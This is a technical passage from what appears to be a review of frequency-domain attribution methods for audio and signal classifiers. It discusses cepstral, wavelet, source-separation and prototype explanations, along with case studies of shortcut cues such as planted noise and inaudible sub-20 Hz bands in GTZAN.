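The simplest change is to group frequency bins into bands. Scores from DFT-LRP and integrated gradients add up to a fixed total, so a band's score is the sum of its bins' scores and can be computed without rerunning the model. FreqRISE scores can't be summed like this, because every bin the model doesn't use has the same background score, and a wide band of unused bins would outrank a narrow band that matters. Mask-based methods have to mask whole bands from the start, as FLEXtime does with its filter bank.

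Summing can also hide information. If half of a band scores +5 and the other half −5, the band's score is zero, the same as for a band the model doesn't use. Charting the positive and negative totals separately avoids this, but the ripples that leakage produces around a tone would then no longer cancel out.

Grouping relevance by harmonics matches hearing better than grouping it by bands. A program estimates the fundamental and adds up the relevance near each multiple of it. Any variation in the fundamental produces a larger variation in hertz at higher harmonics, so the ranges around neighbouring harmonics can overlap. If the fundamental varies by 3% in either direction, the overlap begins at the 17th harmonic, which is near 2,000 Hz for a 120 Hz voice. Groups from different sounds can also include the same bin. For example, 600 Hz is both the fifth harmonic of a 120 Hz voice and the twelfth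 multiple of 50 Hz hum, so dividing the relevance there requires a further assumption.

### Cepstrum and wavelets

The cepstrum gives the harmonic spacing without a separate pitch estimate. Harmonics spaced 120 Hz apart form a regular ripple in the logarithm of the spectrum, and the second transform turns that ripple into one main peak. The peak's position is the duration of one vocal cycle, 8.3 milliseconds for a 120 Hz voice and 4.8 milliseconds for a 210 Hz one.

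Formants change the spectrum more gradually than the harmonic ripple does, so they affect the cepstral coefficients near zero milliseconds. A cepstral map can therefore separate two explanations that look alike on a frequency map. For example, a model that uses pitch and a model that uses vowel quality may both have relevance at the harmonics of a voice, but in the cepstrum the relevance should be near 8.3 milliseconds for the pitch model and near zero for the vowel model.

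The separation works best for one voice in a quiet room. When two people talk at once, the logarithm of the combined spectrum isn't the sum of the two logarithms, so the voices no longer separate cleanly. The logarithm also gives faint frequencies as much influence as loud ones, since doubling a magnitude from 0.001 to 0.002 changes the logarithm by the same amount as doubling it from 1 to 2. If the pitch drifts during a long analysis, the upper harmonics smear and the peak weakens.

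Kechris and colleagues' cepstral maps had the best deletion score for spoken digits, by a tiny margin. The entropy they report for these maps corresponds to relevance spread evenly over about 68 cepstral coefficients, compared with about 550 frequencies when they apply the same method to the Fourier transform. A person therefore has fewer values to inspect, but the entropy doesn't show whether the main peaks fell at the speakers' pitch periods, where a phonetician could interpret them.

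Discrete wavelets divide the range into octaves, which is closer to how people hear than evenly spaced bins are. At 8,000 samples per second, the top band is nominally 2,000 to 4,000 Hz, and each band below it covers the next octave down. The 125 to 250 Hz band contains the upper part of the male range of fundamental frequencies and most of the female range, so a reader can't tell from a high score there which sex's pitch the model detected. The bands of Haar wavelets, the square-edged kind in the benchmark by Kechris and colleagues, also overlap heavily, so "125 to 250 Hz" only loosely describes what a coefficient contains.

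### Separated sources

People talking about music are more likely to mention the singer or the drums than a frequency. AudioLIME, a method for explaining music classifiers, uses such parts as its units. A program separates the recording into estimated sources, which replace the image patches used by the image method LIME. Like LIME, AudioLIME switches the parts on and off in many combinations, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model whose weights become the parts' scores. Five sources give only 32 combinations, so a program can test them all, and people can listen to each source.

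Kelly and Chockler object that source separation lacks fine control, because it isolates whole voices or instruments instead of frequencies. It also fails on recordings with only one source, such as those of actors singing with different emotions in their second dataset, because there is nothing to separate. They add that AudioLIME and MusicLIME, a related method, have not been shown to have any use beyond being interpretable to people.

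The lack of fine control matters most when the cue isn't an instrument. For example, if a genre classifier relies on tape hiss and the separator puts most of the hiss in the drum track, the explanation would give the drums a high score. People listening to that track would hear drums with a little noise, and would probably think the classifier relies on the drums.

Kechris and colleagues used separation outside audio, on recordings of electrical brain activity from epilepsy patients. Independent component analysis split one 19-channel recording into 19 components, and the first contained most of the epileptic activity. Integrated gradients assigned the most relevance to that component and none to the components containing interference. Across patients, keeping only the top-ranked component changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, while keeping only a random one changed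 it by 0.44. Removing the top-ranked component changed it by 0.18, and removing a random one changed it by 0.008.

These results support using a unit that doctors can name. However, the method doesn't transfer directly to ordinary recordings, because it finds only as many sources as there are channels, and a recording from one microphone has one channel. Separating the sources in such a recording requires a different method, often another trained network, whose errors then become part of the explanation.

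### Prototypes

A prototype explains a prediction by pointing to similar recordings in the training data. In *APEX*, Kawa, Howil and colleagues (2026) also object to treating spectrograms as pictures. They propose four kinds of prototype, one for each way a sound can stand out.

- Square prototypes pick out one brief event in a narrow frequency range, such as a chirp or a click.
- Time prototypes average over frequency and find a moment, which suits rhythms and sudden broadband sounds.
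- Frequency prototypes average over time and find a band, which suits an engine's hum or an instrument's timbre.
- Time-frequency prototypes average the previous two.

APEX works inside a trained network that takes spectrograms as input. The network has a grid of features near its output, with D channels at each position in time and frequency. Kawa and colleagues multiply the channels at each position by an invertible matrix U, and multiply the weights of the final layer by U⁻¹. The two multiplications cancel, so the network's predictions don't change. This is the same idea as the virtual inspection layer, except that training determines the transform.

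The training tries to make each channel respond to something different. For channel k, the program finds the position where the channel is strongest according to one of the four schemes and takes the vector p of all D channels there. It then maximises

$$\text{purity} = \frac{|p_k|}{\lVert p\rVert_2}$$

which is 1 when only channel k is active. A vector with 3 in its own channel, 4 in another and zeros elsewhere has a purity of 3/5. Finally, the program selects the training recordings that activate each channel most strongly, and a person can listen to them. In an example with the call of a golden-crowned kinglet, a small bird, Kawa and colleagues found that the prototypes looked like random noise before this training and matched features of the call afterwards.

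Purity measures whether channels are separate, not whether a person can name what they detect. A channel that responds only to the hiss of one microphone can have perfect purity. If all the recordings it selects contain the same bird, a listener will hear the bird and may think the channel detects it. Highlighting a frequency band in each prototype helps narrow down what the channel detects, but the network's internal grid is coarser than the spectrogram, so the band may contain both the call and the hiss. Adding some recordings with the bird but no hiss, and others with the hiss but no bird, would separate the two.

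Kawa and colleagues compare APEX with Grad-CAM and LIME on bird sounds. Grad-CAM gave diffuse heatmaps and LIME gave fragments that didn't follow the outlines of the calls, while the APEX regions were compact. Compact regions are easier to describe, but regions that follow the call aren't necessarily more accurate, because a classifier can also rely on the background. Kawa and colleagues also cite work on speech classifiers in which attributions differed between networks trained from different random starting points, even when their predictions matched. Those attributions depended strongly on the size of the units, which suggests repeating any explanation with larger and smaller units before relying on its details.

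### Who should choose the domain?

Given so many possible units, Kechris and colleagues argue that choosing one is part of the explanation task and should be left to the user. In each of their case studies, they describe the signal, state the question, and use knowledge of the field to select a domain. For the heart-rate network, the question was whether it followed the pulse or interference such as arm movement, so frequency was the natural domain. For a forecasting network, they divided the input into a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern. The resulting map showed, more directly than a frequency map would have, that the network's long-range errors came mostly from underestimating the trend, by 21%, while it estimated the seasonal part to within about 5%.

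As on AudioMNIST, they found that no domain was always best. One benchmark measures how far a model's output moves when top-ranked features are replaced, and higher scores are better. On brain recordings, the cepstrum scored 0.795 and the Fourier transform 0.141. On semiconductor manufacturing data, the Fourier transform scored 0.772 and the cepstrum 0.244. These scores come from replacing features with averages. With zeros instead, the Fourier transform's lead on the semiconductor data shrank to 0.772 against 0.647, so part of that lead came from the choice of replacement.

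Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice or wrong prior knowledge gives clean-looking maps that can mislead. They give no example in their appendix on the method's limitations, but one is easy to construct.

Take a one-second tone of 1,000 Hz whose loudness pulses four times a second:

$$x(t) = (1+\cos 2\pi 4t)\,\cos 2\pi 1000t$$

Suppose a model detects the pulsing by squaring the recording, multiplying it by a 4 Hz cosine and averaging over the second. Its output for this sound is 0.5. The Fourier transform of the sound has a peak at 1,000 Hz and two smaller ones at 996 and 1,004 Hz. Integrated gradients, with silence as the baseline, attributes 0.25 to the 1,000 Hz peak and 0.125 to each of the smaller ones, which adds up to the output. On a chart from 0 to 4,000 Hz, the three peaks look like one line at 1,000 Hz.

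The model detects pulsing at 4 Hz. Its output is zero for a steady 1,000 Hz tone and still 0.5 for the same pulses on a 600 Hz tone. Most people would nevertheless conclude from the map that it detects a 1,000 Hz tone. The usual checks don't reveal the mistake. The scores add up correctly, and deleting the 1,000 Hz bin reduces the output to zero, so the map would do very well in a deletion test. An expert who zoomed in might recognise the 4 Hz spacing as a sign of pulsing. Everyone else would need a map over the rate at which loudness changes, which would attribute the whole output to 4 Hz. Cross-domain Integrated Gradients can't produce such a map from the squared recording, because the method requires an invertible transform and squaring discards the sign of every sample.

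Users can't detect a poor choice of domain by checking completeness, because the scores add up to the output in every domain that the method allows. Kechris and colleagues suggest automatic selection as future work, but this would not be safe, because a program that selected the domain with the simplest maps would have chosen Haar wavelets for AudioMNIST, despite their poor deletion scores.

Kelly and Chockler, who avoid calling their frequency sets explanations, reject the premise that the units should be meaningful to people. Training reduces a model's errors whether or not people can understand the cues it uses. Their results fit this view. One genre classifier needed on average only 0.11% of a clip's frequencies, about 260 out of 240,000, to label it as classical. Another needed about 20%, or 49,000, for country. They found no sign that any of the classifiers used relevant musical knowledge.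 Describing such sets in musical terms could give the impression that the model uses musical concepts.

This is a good reason not to assume that a model's cues have names, but FreqReX still depends on a choice of domain. It looks for small sets of Fourier frequencies, so it favours cues that occupy few frequencies. For a model that detects a click, the set would include a large share of the spectrum and look complicated, although the cue is simple. The 49,000 frequencies for country music could reflect a complicated cue, or a simple one that takes many frequencies to describe.

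Users can treat the choice of domain as a guess about what the model responds to, and test it on new sounds. For the pulsing tone, a frequency map suggests that moving the pulses to 600 Hz would remove the response, while a map over loudness changes suggests it would make no difference. Running the model on one synthetic recording is enough to decide between them.

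## Cases where frequency attributions exposed or missed a model's real cue

In a few studies, researchers planted a cue in the training data or confirmed a model's cue by changing the sound. These studies let readers compare a frequency map with what the model does.

### Noise planted in spoken zeros

Vielhaben and colleagues added pink noise, a hiss whose power falls as frequency rises, only to the spoken zeros in AudioMNIST. They trained one waveform network on these recordings and another on the originals. Both were about 94% accurate, so accuracy alone did not reveal the problem. But the network trained with the noise classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit the speaker had said.

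In the frequency maps of a spoken zero, the ordinary network had its relevance at the fundamental and harmonics, while the network trained with noise had it between 0 and 50 Hz. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that such a shortcut becomes detectable only on a frequency axis. Their own time map weakens this claim, because it showed relevance before and after the spoken digit for the network trained with noise but not for the ordinary one, and relevance where nobody speaks is already suspicious. The frequency map also shows what kind of sound is involved.

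It doesn't fully identify the cue, though. Pink noise has equal power in every octave, so about 47% of its power between 1 and 4,000 Hz lies below 50 Hz, in little more than 1% of the bins. A map that merely followed loudness would peak there too, even if the network detected the noise at 3,000 Hz. A researcher could test this by adding only the noise above 50 Hz to other digits. If the network still labelled them as zeros, it would not need the noise below 50 Hz, and the peak would only show where the noise is loudest.

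A stricter version of the experiment would include a decoy, such as an equally strong hum in every recording. The hum wouldn't help a network tell the digits apart, so a map that marks it probably reflects loudness.

Vielhaben and colleagues also report a shortcut they had not planted, in a network that classifies single heartbeats from ECG recordings into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex, a sharp spike that cardiologists examine, but the frequency map assigned much of the relevance to bin 0, the average level of the recording. Bin 0 had the highest relevance in 44.3% of the test beats, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the average level instead of medical features.

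This conclusion is less secure than the one about pink noise, because it rests on the maps alone. Each beat was padded to 1.5 seconds, so its average level can depend on its duration, which cardiologists do use. To test whether the network relies on average level, duration or both, one could rerun it on recordings with their average subtracted and on beats stretched without changing their average.

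### Comparing waveform and spectrum models

Vielhaben and colleagues used the same maps to compare their waveform and spectrum networks for recognising a speaker's sex. They averaged the relevance over 3,000 test recordings, half of them by women, and listed the frequencies where it exceeded the 90th percentile.

| Speakers | Waveform network | Spectrum network |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz | 83–160 Hz, and 24 frequencies within 293–300, 335–340 and 423–436 Hz |
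| Women | 182–255 and 392–487 Hz | 157–253 and 18–20 Hz |

They conclude that the waveform network uses the fundamental and one or two harmonics, while the spectrum network uses mostly the fundamental. The correlation of 0.43 between the two networks' relevance scores is consistent with this, although phase may account for part of the difference.

The band from 18 to 20 Hz is the most interesting entry because no speaking voice has a fundamental there. Vielhaben and colleagues attribute it to noise. If the women's recordings contained slightly more rumble than the men's, the network could have learned to use it. But the band could also have made the list with very little relevance, because a percentile cutoff always admits the same share of frequencies. The spectrum network's bands cover about 100 bins for each sex, which suggests a percentile taken over roughly the lowest 1,000 Hz. If nearly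 all the relevance for women lay between 157 and 253 Hz, the three bins from 18 to 20 Hz could have been included with very low scores. Retesting the network with everything below 50 Hz filtered out would show whether its 98% accuracy depends on this band.

Frommholz and colleagues made a similar comparison on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city sounds in ten classes. A waveform network and YAMNet, which takes mel spectrograms as input, had nearly equal test accuracy (54.9% and 53.5%), but their most relevant frequencies often differed.

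| Class | Waveform network | YAMNet |
|---|---|---|
| Children playing | 528 Hz | 482 Hz |
| Car horn | 791 Hz | 201 Hz |
| Drilling | 1,414 Hz | 528 Hz |
| Engine idling | 71 Hz | 236 Hz |

These values can mislead because Frommholz and colleagues found the most relevant mel band in each clip and then averaged the band numbers over the class. If relevance peaked in a low band for half the drilling clips and in a high band for the other half, the average would fall in between, where no clip had its peak. A histogram of the peaks for each class would show whether this happened.

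Frommholz and colleagues then removed low frequencies from the sounds, removed high frequencies, and shifted the pitch of sirens by seven semitones, which raises every frequency by about half or lowers it by about a third.

| Change | Waveform network | YAMNet |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies removed | −4.4 points | −18.2 points |
| High frequencies removed | −3.9 points | −8.5 points |
| Sirens shifted by seven semitones | −9.7 points | −25.0 points |

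They conclude that YAMNet depends more on pitch. The maps alone could not have established this because they don't show what happens when the pitch changes.

The filter test also casts doubt on the list of most relevant frequencies. The paper's text gives the cut-off for removing low frequencies as 3,000 Hz, but a table caption gives 300 Hz. A 3,000 Hz cut-off would have removed the listed frequency for every class, and the waveform network's small loss of accuracy would contradict its maps. A 300 Hz cut-off is more plausible, but it would still have removed the listed frequencies for idling engines and air conditioners (71 and 201 Hz), which make up a quarter of the test clips. If the network had been left guessing on these two classes, its overall accuracy would have fallen by about 16 points instead of 4.4.

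The training procedure probably explains the small loss. Frommholz and colleagues trained both networks with random band filters that removed sound below a cut-off between 500 and 1,200 Hz. The waveform network had therefore been trained to recognise engines without the frequencies that its maps showed as most relevant.

### Inaudible frequencies in GTZAN

Andén and Mallat's *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (2013) reported an error rate of 8.6% in classifying GTZAN's ten music genres. Its features come from the scattering transform, which passes a recording through a bank of wavelet filters, takes the magnitude of each output, and passes the results through another bank. *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) investigated why systems using these features did so well.

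The study started from the program instead of a relevance map, tracing each feature to the frequencies it measures. Of the 85 features in the first layer, 12 come from bands centred below 20 Hz, which people can't hear. A decision tree trained on only those 12 features identified the genre 60.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

This shows that the inaudible band contained information about the labels, but not that the original type of classifier used it. To test this, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues weakened everything below 20 Hz in the test clips by at least 30 decibels, to a thousandth of its power or less. They heard no difference between the filtered and unfiltered clips, but the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply. "Artists separated" in the table means that no artist appears in both the training and test clips, and repeated and distorted clips were removed.

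| Features and split | Original clips | Filtered clips |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, random split | 79.2% | 31.6% |
| First and second layers, random split | 88.0% | 50.8% |
| First layer, artists separated | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| First and second layers, artists separated | 66.5% | 44.5% |

*Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, 2019) tested 3,840 systems built from 12 feature sets and 8 learning algorithms. Removing the inaudible band below 20 Hz lowered the average recall of systems with scattering features by 41 to 57%, and of systems with other features by less than 4%. The recordings contained the cue for every system, but most feature sets don't cover frequencies that low.

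This cue, which lies below 20 Hz, would be easy to miss on a frequency map. GTZAN's clips have 22,050 samples per second, so a full map runs to 11,025 Hz. The band below 20 Hz takes up 0.18% of a linear axis, or about two pixels on a chart 1,000 pixels wide. Finding such a cue would require a logarithmic axis or a separate total for the inaudible band.

### Small sets of frequencies that keep the label

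In January 2026, Kelly and Chockler applied FreqReX, their tool for finding sufficient sets of frequencies, to five genre classifiers on GTZAN and three classifiers of emotion in singing. All eight classifiers are publicly available and are built on large pretrained audio models.

Kelly and Chockler also added together the sufficient sets of many clips from one genre and checked whether the classifier still gave the same label. A success rate of 1 in the table means all the sets for the genre could be combined without changing the label. The ranges cover the five classifiers.

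| Genre | Share of frequencies that was sufficient | Success rate of combined sets |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.1–2.2% | 0.94–1.00 |
| Hip-hop | 0.1–4.7% | 0.49–1.00 |
| Blues | 0.3–6.3% | 0.57–1.00 |
| Jazz | 0.3–9.6% | 0.60–1.00 |
| Metal | 0.7–14.6% | 0.52–1.00 |
| Pop | 2.0–12.1% | 0.75–1.00 |
| Reggae | 1.8–10.9% | 0.61–1.00 |
| Country | 10.4–22.4% | 0.70–0.94 |
| Disco | 7.9–41.2% | 0.00–0.97 |
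| Rock | 10.5–40.4% | 0.73–0.94 |

For three of the classifiers, the sets from all 99 correctly labelled classical clips could be combined into one sound that the classifier still labelled as classical. The sound doesn't resemble music at all. Hearing it is useful because it shows that the classifier accepts such a sound as classical, though it doesn't show what the classifier detects.

One possible explanation is that the classifiers default to certain labels for unusual sounds. Kelly and Chockler also removed the necessary frequencies from each clip and asked the classifier to label what remained. Whisper and Wav2Vec2 most often chose classical. One DistilHuBERT model most often chose hip-hop (409 times), which was also among the most common labels for the other. In all four classifiers, the same genre also needed the smallest sufficient sets. If a classifier labels most thin, incomplete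 sounds as classical, then a few hundred frequencies from a classical clip will be "sufficient" whatever they contain. Running the classifier on random sets of the same size, taken from clips of every genre, would show how often this happens.

The frequency counts suggest that two of the classifiers may use another shortcut. Their necessary sets for hip-hop, metal and pop included a small cluster near 8,000 Hz, where Kelly and Chockler expect no musical information. These classifiers take 16,000 samples per second, so 8,000 Hz is the top of their range. Converting the recordings to that rate could have produced the cluster. Filtering out the top few hundred hertz would test whether the labels depend on it.

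### What changing one frequency shows

Kelly and Chockler also used the rankings to change labels. They altered the amplitude of the highest-ranked sufficient frequency, then of more frequencies in ranked order until the label changed, up to a limit of 1,000 frequencies.

The paper's abstract states that changing one frequency out of about 240,000 changes the label 58% of the time. That is too high as a general figure, because in the results table 0.58 belongs to one genre classifier, and the other four genre classifiers range from 0.18 to 0.48. These figures also appear to be shares of successful attempts rather than of all recordings. The text describes the emotion classifier's result this way, stating that 79% of successful attempts needed only one frequency. For the Wav2Vec2 genre classifier, the table gives 0.69 for five frequencies but an overall success rate of 0.55, which would be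 impossible if both were shares of all recordings. Multiplying the one-frequency figure by the overall success rate then gives the share of all recordings whose label changed with one frequency.

| Classifier | Label changed with up to 1,000 frequencies | One frequency was enough, share of successes | One frequency was enough, share of all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: DistilHuBERT 1 | 79% | 58% | 46% |
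| Genre: DistilHuBERT 2 | 78% | 48% | 37% |
| Genre: Wav2Vec2 | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| Genre: Whisper | 82% | 25% | 21% |
| Genre: AST | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Emotion: Wav2Vec2 | 99% | 79% | 78% |
| Emotion: DistilHuBERT | 75% | 35% | 26% |
| Emotion: Whisper | 99% | 9% | 9% |

The average for the genre classifiers is still striking, at about 27%, but each "frequency" here is one bin of a thirty-second clip, about 0.03 Hz wide. The semitone above A at 440 Hz covers nearly 800 bins. Changing one bin adds or removes part of a steady tone that lasts the whole clip, which doesn't correspond to any named musical feature.

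Kelly and Chockler add that these changes are often lost in an ordinary WAV file, because the format rounds every sample to a whole number. They work reliably only if the unrounded values go straight to the classifier. If a change that small switches the label, the clip lies close to the boundary between two labels, but the difference between the genres isn't necessarily at that frequency. Equally large changes at randomly chosen frequencies would provide a comparison.

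### From a peak to a claim about the model

When a frequency map peaks at a frequency f, people usually infer that the model relies on f. This inference requires four premises.

1. The frequency f is a separate feature, with an effect of its own.
2. Removing f changes nothing else in what the model receives.
3. No other frequency could replace f.
4. The name people give to f describes what the model detects.

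Premises 3 and 4 are unnecessary if "the model relies on f" means only that f contributed to one output. But predicting how the model will handle new recordings requires the stronger claim, and each premise can be false.

### Is the frequency a separate feature?

Leakage makes this premise doubtful for neighbouring bins. The premise also fails when the cue is a relation between frequencies that are far apart, as it is in human hearing. Listeners usually hear a pitch of 200 Hz in a sound with components at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, although it contains nothing at 200 Hz. The three waves line up every 5 milliseconds, the period of a 200 Hz tone. This effect, called the missing fundamental, is why a man's voice keeps its pitch over a telephone line that removes its lowest frequencies.

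The earlier pulsing detector responds to the same relation if it multiplies the squared recording by a 200 Hz cosine instead of a 4 Hz one. Squaring produces a component at the difference between any two frequencies in the sound. For three cosines of amplitude 1 at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, two pairs differ by 200 Hz, and each pair contributes ½, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients with silence as the baseline splits each pair's contribution equally between its two frequencies. The resulting map assigns ¼ to 400 Hz, ½ to 600 Hz, ¼ to 800 Hz and nothing to 200 Hz.

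As with the pulsing tone, the highest peak is misleading, because a 600 Hz tone alone gives an output of zero, as does each of the other two. Running the model on each component alone and then on all of them together tests for this. If the separate outputs don't add up to the joint output, the peaks on the map are parts of a combined cue.

A similar check could clarify whether the speaker-sex networks follow the lowest peak or the spacing between harmonics. If a man's voice has a fundamental of 120 Hz, removing only the fundamental leaves harmonics at 240, 360, 480 Hz and so on, still spaced 120 Hz apart. Removing every odd-numbered harmonic, including the fundamental, leaves 240, 480, 720 Hz and so on, spaced 240 Hz apart. The lowest peak is at 240 Hz in both versions, so a network that follows it should label both as a woman. A network that follows the spacing should change its label only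 for the version without odd harmonics.

### Does removing it change anything else?

The study of inaudible frequencies in GTZAN shows how hard this premise is to meet, even with careful filtering. The fifth-order Butterworth filter used in 2016 has a gradual slope. If it weakens sound just below 20 Hz by 30 decibels in a single pass, it also halves the power at 40 Hz, which people can hear. The 2019 study used a much steeper filter, with its whole transition between 19 and 20 Hz, and still found large losses, so the slope wasn't the main cause.

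The system takes the logarithm of each band's strength, so weakening a band by 30 decibels lowers its feature by about 3.5. Twelve of the 85 first-layer features therefore shift together, perhaps to values that no training clip had. The classifier compares each clip with stored training examples, so it has little basis for classifying a clip that is far from all of them, even if the other 73 features are unchanged.

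With artists separated between training and test data, a decision tree trained only on the 12 inaudible features reached 22.5% accuracy, 12.5 points better than guessing. Filtering out the same frequencies lowered the first-layer system's accuracy by 32.5 points. The features could be more informative in combination with others, but part of the drop probably occurred because the filtered input was unusual, not because information was missing.

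Kelly and Chockler have also become more cautious about this premise. In January they argued that removing frequencies reduces the risk of unnatural inputs. In April they wrote in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) that all of FreqReX's altered sounds fall outside the training distribution and probably involve some leakage.

Swapping a frequency band between recordings alters the input less than removing it, because every feature keeps a value that occurs in real music. For example, a researcher could swap the inaudible bands of a jazz clip and a metal clip. If the model then labels the jazz clip as metal and the metal clip as jazz, it relies on that band.

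Retraining without the band also avoids the unusual input, but Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues warn in the 2019 study that applying the same fixed change to training and test clips may leave the correlation with the labels intact. The scattering features are logarithms, so weakening a band by a fixed amount mostly subtracts a constant from them, and a retrained classifier could still use the remaining differences. Deleting the 12 features, or replacing the band with the same noise in every clip, would remove the information.

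### Could another frequency replace it?

Kelly and Chockler think a recording probably has several sufficient sets of frequencies, as researchers have found for images, but FreqReX reports only one. If so, removing a frequency that contributed may leave the label unchanged, as with the earlier classifier that needed either a 120 Hz or a 240 Hz peak. The waveform network for city sounds may be a real example, since it lost so little when the low frequencies were removed.

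A researcher can list substitutes by finding a sufficient set, deleting it from the recording, searching the remainder for another set that gives the same label, and repeating these steps until the label changes. The remainder's label needs the same control as before, because if the model has a default label, almost any leftover sound can look like a substitute.

Testing what a trained model uses requires changing that model's input. If a new model trained without the band reaches the same accuracy, the rest of the data contain enough information for the task, but the original model may still depend on the band. Training a model only on the band, as with the decision tree for GTZAN, shows what information the band contains.

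The April study also tested whether a set sufficient for one model is sufficient for others. For music genres, this was true about 26% of the time. Kelly and Chockler had earlier found that five genre classifiers had similar peaks in their average maps, and inferred that the models had learned broadly the same patterns. The transfer result weakens that inference, because two models can have peaks at the same frequencies and still require different sets. An explanation of one classifier therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another with a similar map.

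### Does the name describe what the model detects?

The obvious musical or physical interpretation of a frequency range can be wrong. In 2019, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues studied a genre classifier that relied on frequencies below 20 Hz. They rejected hip-hop's deep bass drums as the explanation because removing those frequencies lowered recall for hip-hop by only 5.5% on average, but for jazz by 37.2%. There is no obvious reason for jazz to contain a special pattern in that range.

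Recording conditions may play a part, since clips by the same artist probably come from similar sessions. In support of this, the decision tree's accuracy on the inaudible band fell from 60.4% to 22.5% when the test clips came from new artists and the faulty clips were removed. The features mostly helped the tree recognise particular artists or recordings, so it would be wrong to say that it had learned "bass" or even "genre".

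Tuning could mislead people in the same way. *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification* (Qin and Lerch, 2019) considers whether a genre classifier may depend on the reference pitch to which musicians tune, which is irrelevant to genre. If most training recordings of one genre were tuned slightly high, the classifier could be detecting the difference between 440 and 442 Hz, while a map with a peak at 442 Hz would suggest that it detects the note A. Qin and Lerch tested for this dependence by shifting the pitch of the recordings and measuring the change in accuracy. A shift of 2 Hz at 440 Hz is about a twelfth of a semitone, which leaves the melody and the genre intact, so a change in the predicted label would suggest that the classifier relies on tuning.

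Researchers can generally test a proposed name for a cue, such as "a 200 Hz pitch", by creating one sound that has the pitch but none of the frequencies on the map, and another that has some of those frequencies but not the pitch. The model that squares its input gives the same output for components at 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 Hz as for components at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, which rules out "a 600 Hz tone" as a description. But it also gives the same output for components at 450, 650 and 850 Hz, which aren't multiples of 200 Hz, so "a 200 Hz pitch" isn't quite right either. The model detects a spacing of 200 Hz between components, whatever pitch they produce.
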